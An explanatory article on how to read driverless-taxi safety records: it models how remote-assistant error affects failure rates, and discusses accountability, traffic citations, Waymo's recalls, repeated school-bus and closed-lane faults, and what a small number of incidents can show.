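A driverless car's record covers the software and the remote assistants together, and a simple calculation shows how each affects it. Suppose a car needs help once in 1,000 miles. It fails to notice this in a proportion q of cases, and when it does ask, the assistant gives a wrong or late answer in a proportion r. The rate of failures per mile is then:

(1/1,000) × (q + (1 − q) × r)

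| The car doesn't ask (q) | The assistant is wrong or late (r) | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 17,000 |

When the software becomes ten times better at asking for help, the distance between failures less than doubles, because the assistants then cause most of the failures. In the last row the software is the same as in the first, but the assistants do worse, perhaps because the company has given each of them more cars to look after. The service then fails about three times as often.

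A driverless taxi's good record is evidence about its future only if the human assistance it receives stays as good as it was. The number of assistants, their training and the quality of the connection are all part of the taxi's conditions of use. Koopman asks what happens during a communications blackout, and worries that companies will be under pressure to save money by using cheap call centres.

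The record is also weaker evidence about the software alone, because people make some of the hardest decisions. But the software does nearly all the steering and braking, and a remote assistant couldn't have reacted in time to the child in Santa Monica. The low injury rate is therefore probably due much more to the software than to the assistants. The assistants may contribute a lot in slow, confusing situations, where the car can wait for an answer.

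It is also unclear who should be held responsible for a mistake. Companies compare remote assistance to phoning a friend for advice, where the driver remains responsible. Koopman objects that a machine can't be held accountable, so the comparison leaves nobody responsible. He thinks a remote assistant and the assistant's employer should be accountable wherever a human operator would be, but only for harm they could have avoided.

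Traffic law was not written for cars without drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025), Texas and Arizona let officers cite the car's registered owner, while a new California law, due to take effect in July 2026, would let police report violations to the DMV. Citation counts from different states therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

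### Routine refinement or repeated failure

Waymo describes its recalls as a normal part of improving the cars. After the two in November 2026, a spokesperson called them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company has also said that a recall gives notice of a software fix and doesn't mean the cars come off the road.

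In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because older software had sometimes driven them into chains, gates and similar barriers, causing at least seven minor crashes. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that every car had received the repair months earlier, but that a manufacturer must still report a safety defect after fixing it. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of danger. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly could have more recalls than a careless one.

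Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the school bus in Atlanta an "edge case". Koopman accepts the term for anything that training covered too thinly, however common on the road, but complains that companies use it to suggest that a failure hardly matters. Stopped school buses appear on American streets every school day, and the software was unprepared for them only because its developers had not tested the new predictions well enough against the old priorities.

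Koopman also argues that aviation would not be as safe as it is if engineers had waited for crashes before fixing problems. He thinks driverless cars will easily need another decade to handle enough unusual situations on their own, if they ever can. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers.

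The critics' best evidence is that some faults recurred after Waymo tried to fix them. Cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the 2025 update. They also entered closed freeway lanes in May, after Waymo had responded to the April entries, and again in the autumn, after the June remedy. Recalls for a series of different faults would fit Waymo's account, in which engineers remove problems as they find them, but these were repeats of the same faults. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's injury rate has stayed low throughout, but neither fact shows that these repairs worked.

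Waymo points out that none of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. It said the same of the school-bus fault, and added that the cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions were fully working as they passed the buses. Those systems are a real protection, because a car that breaks a traffic rule may still brake for a child or a road worker. Koopman answers that a dangerous event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because as the fleet grows, such events will eventually hurt someone. Eleven incidents are too few to tell how likely a collision is. Even if they were independent, the absence of collisions would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of one in such an incident is below about 24%.
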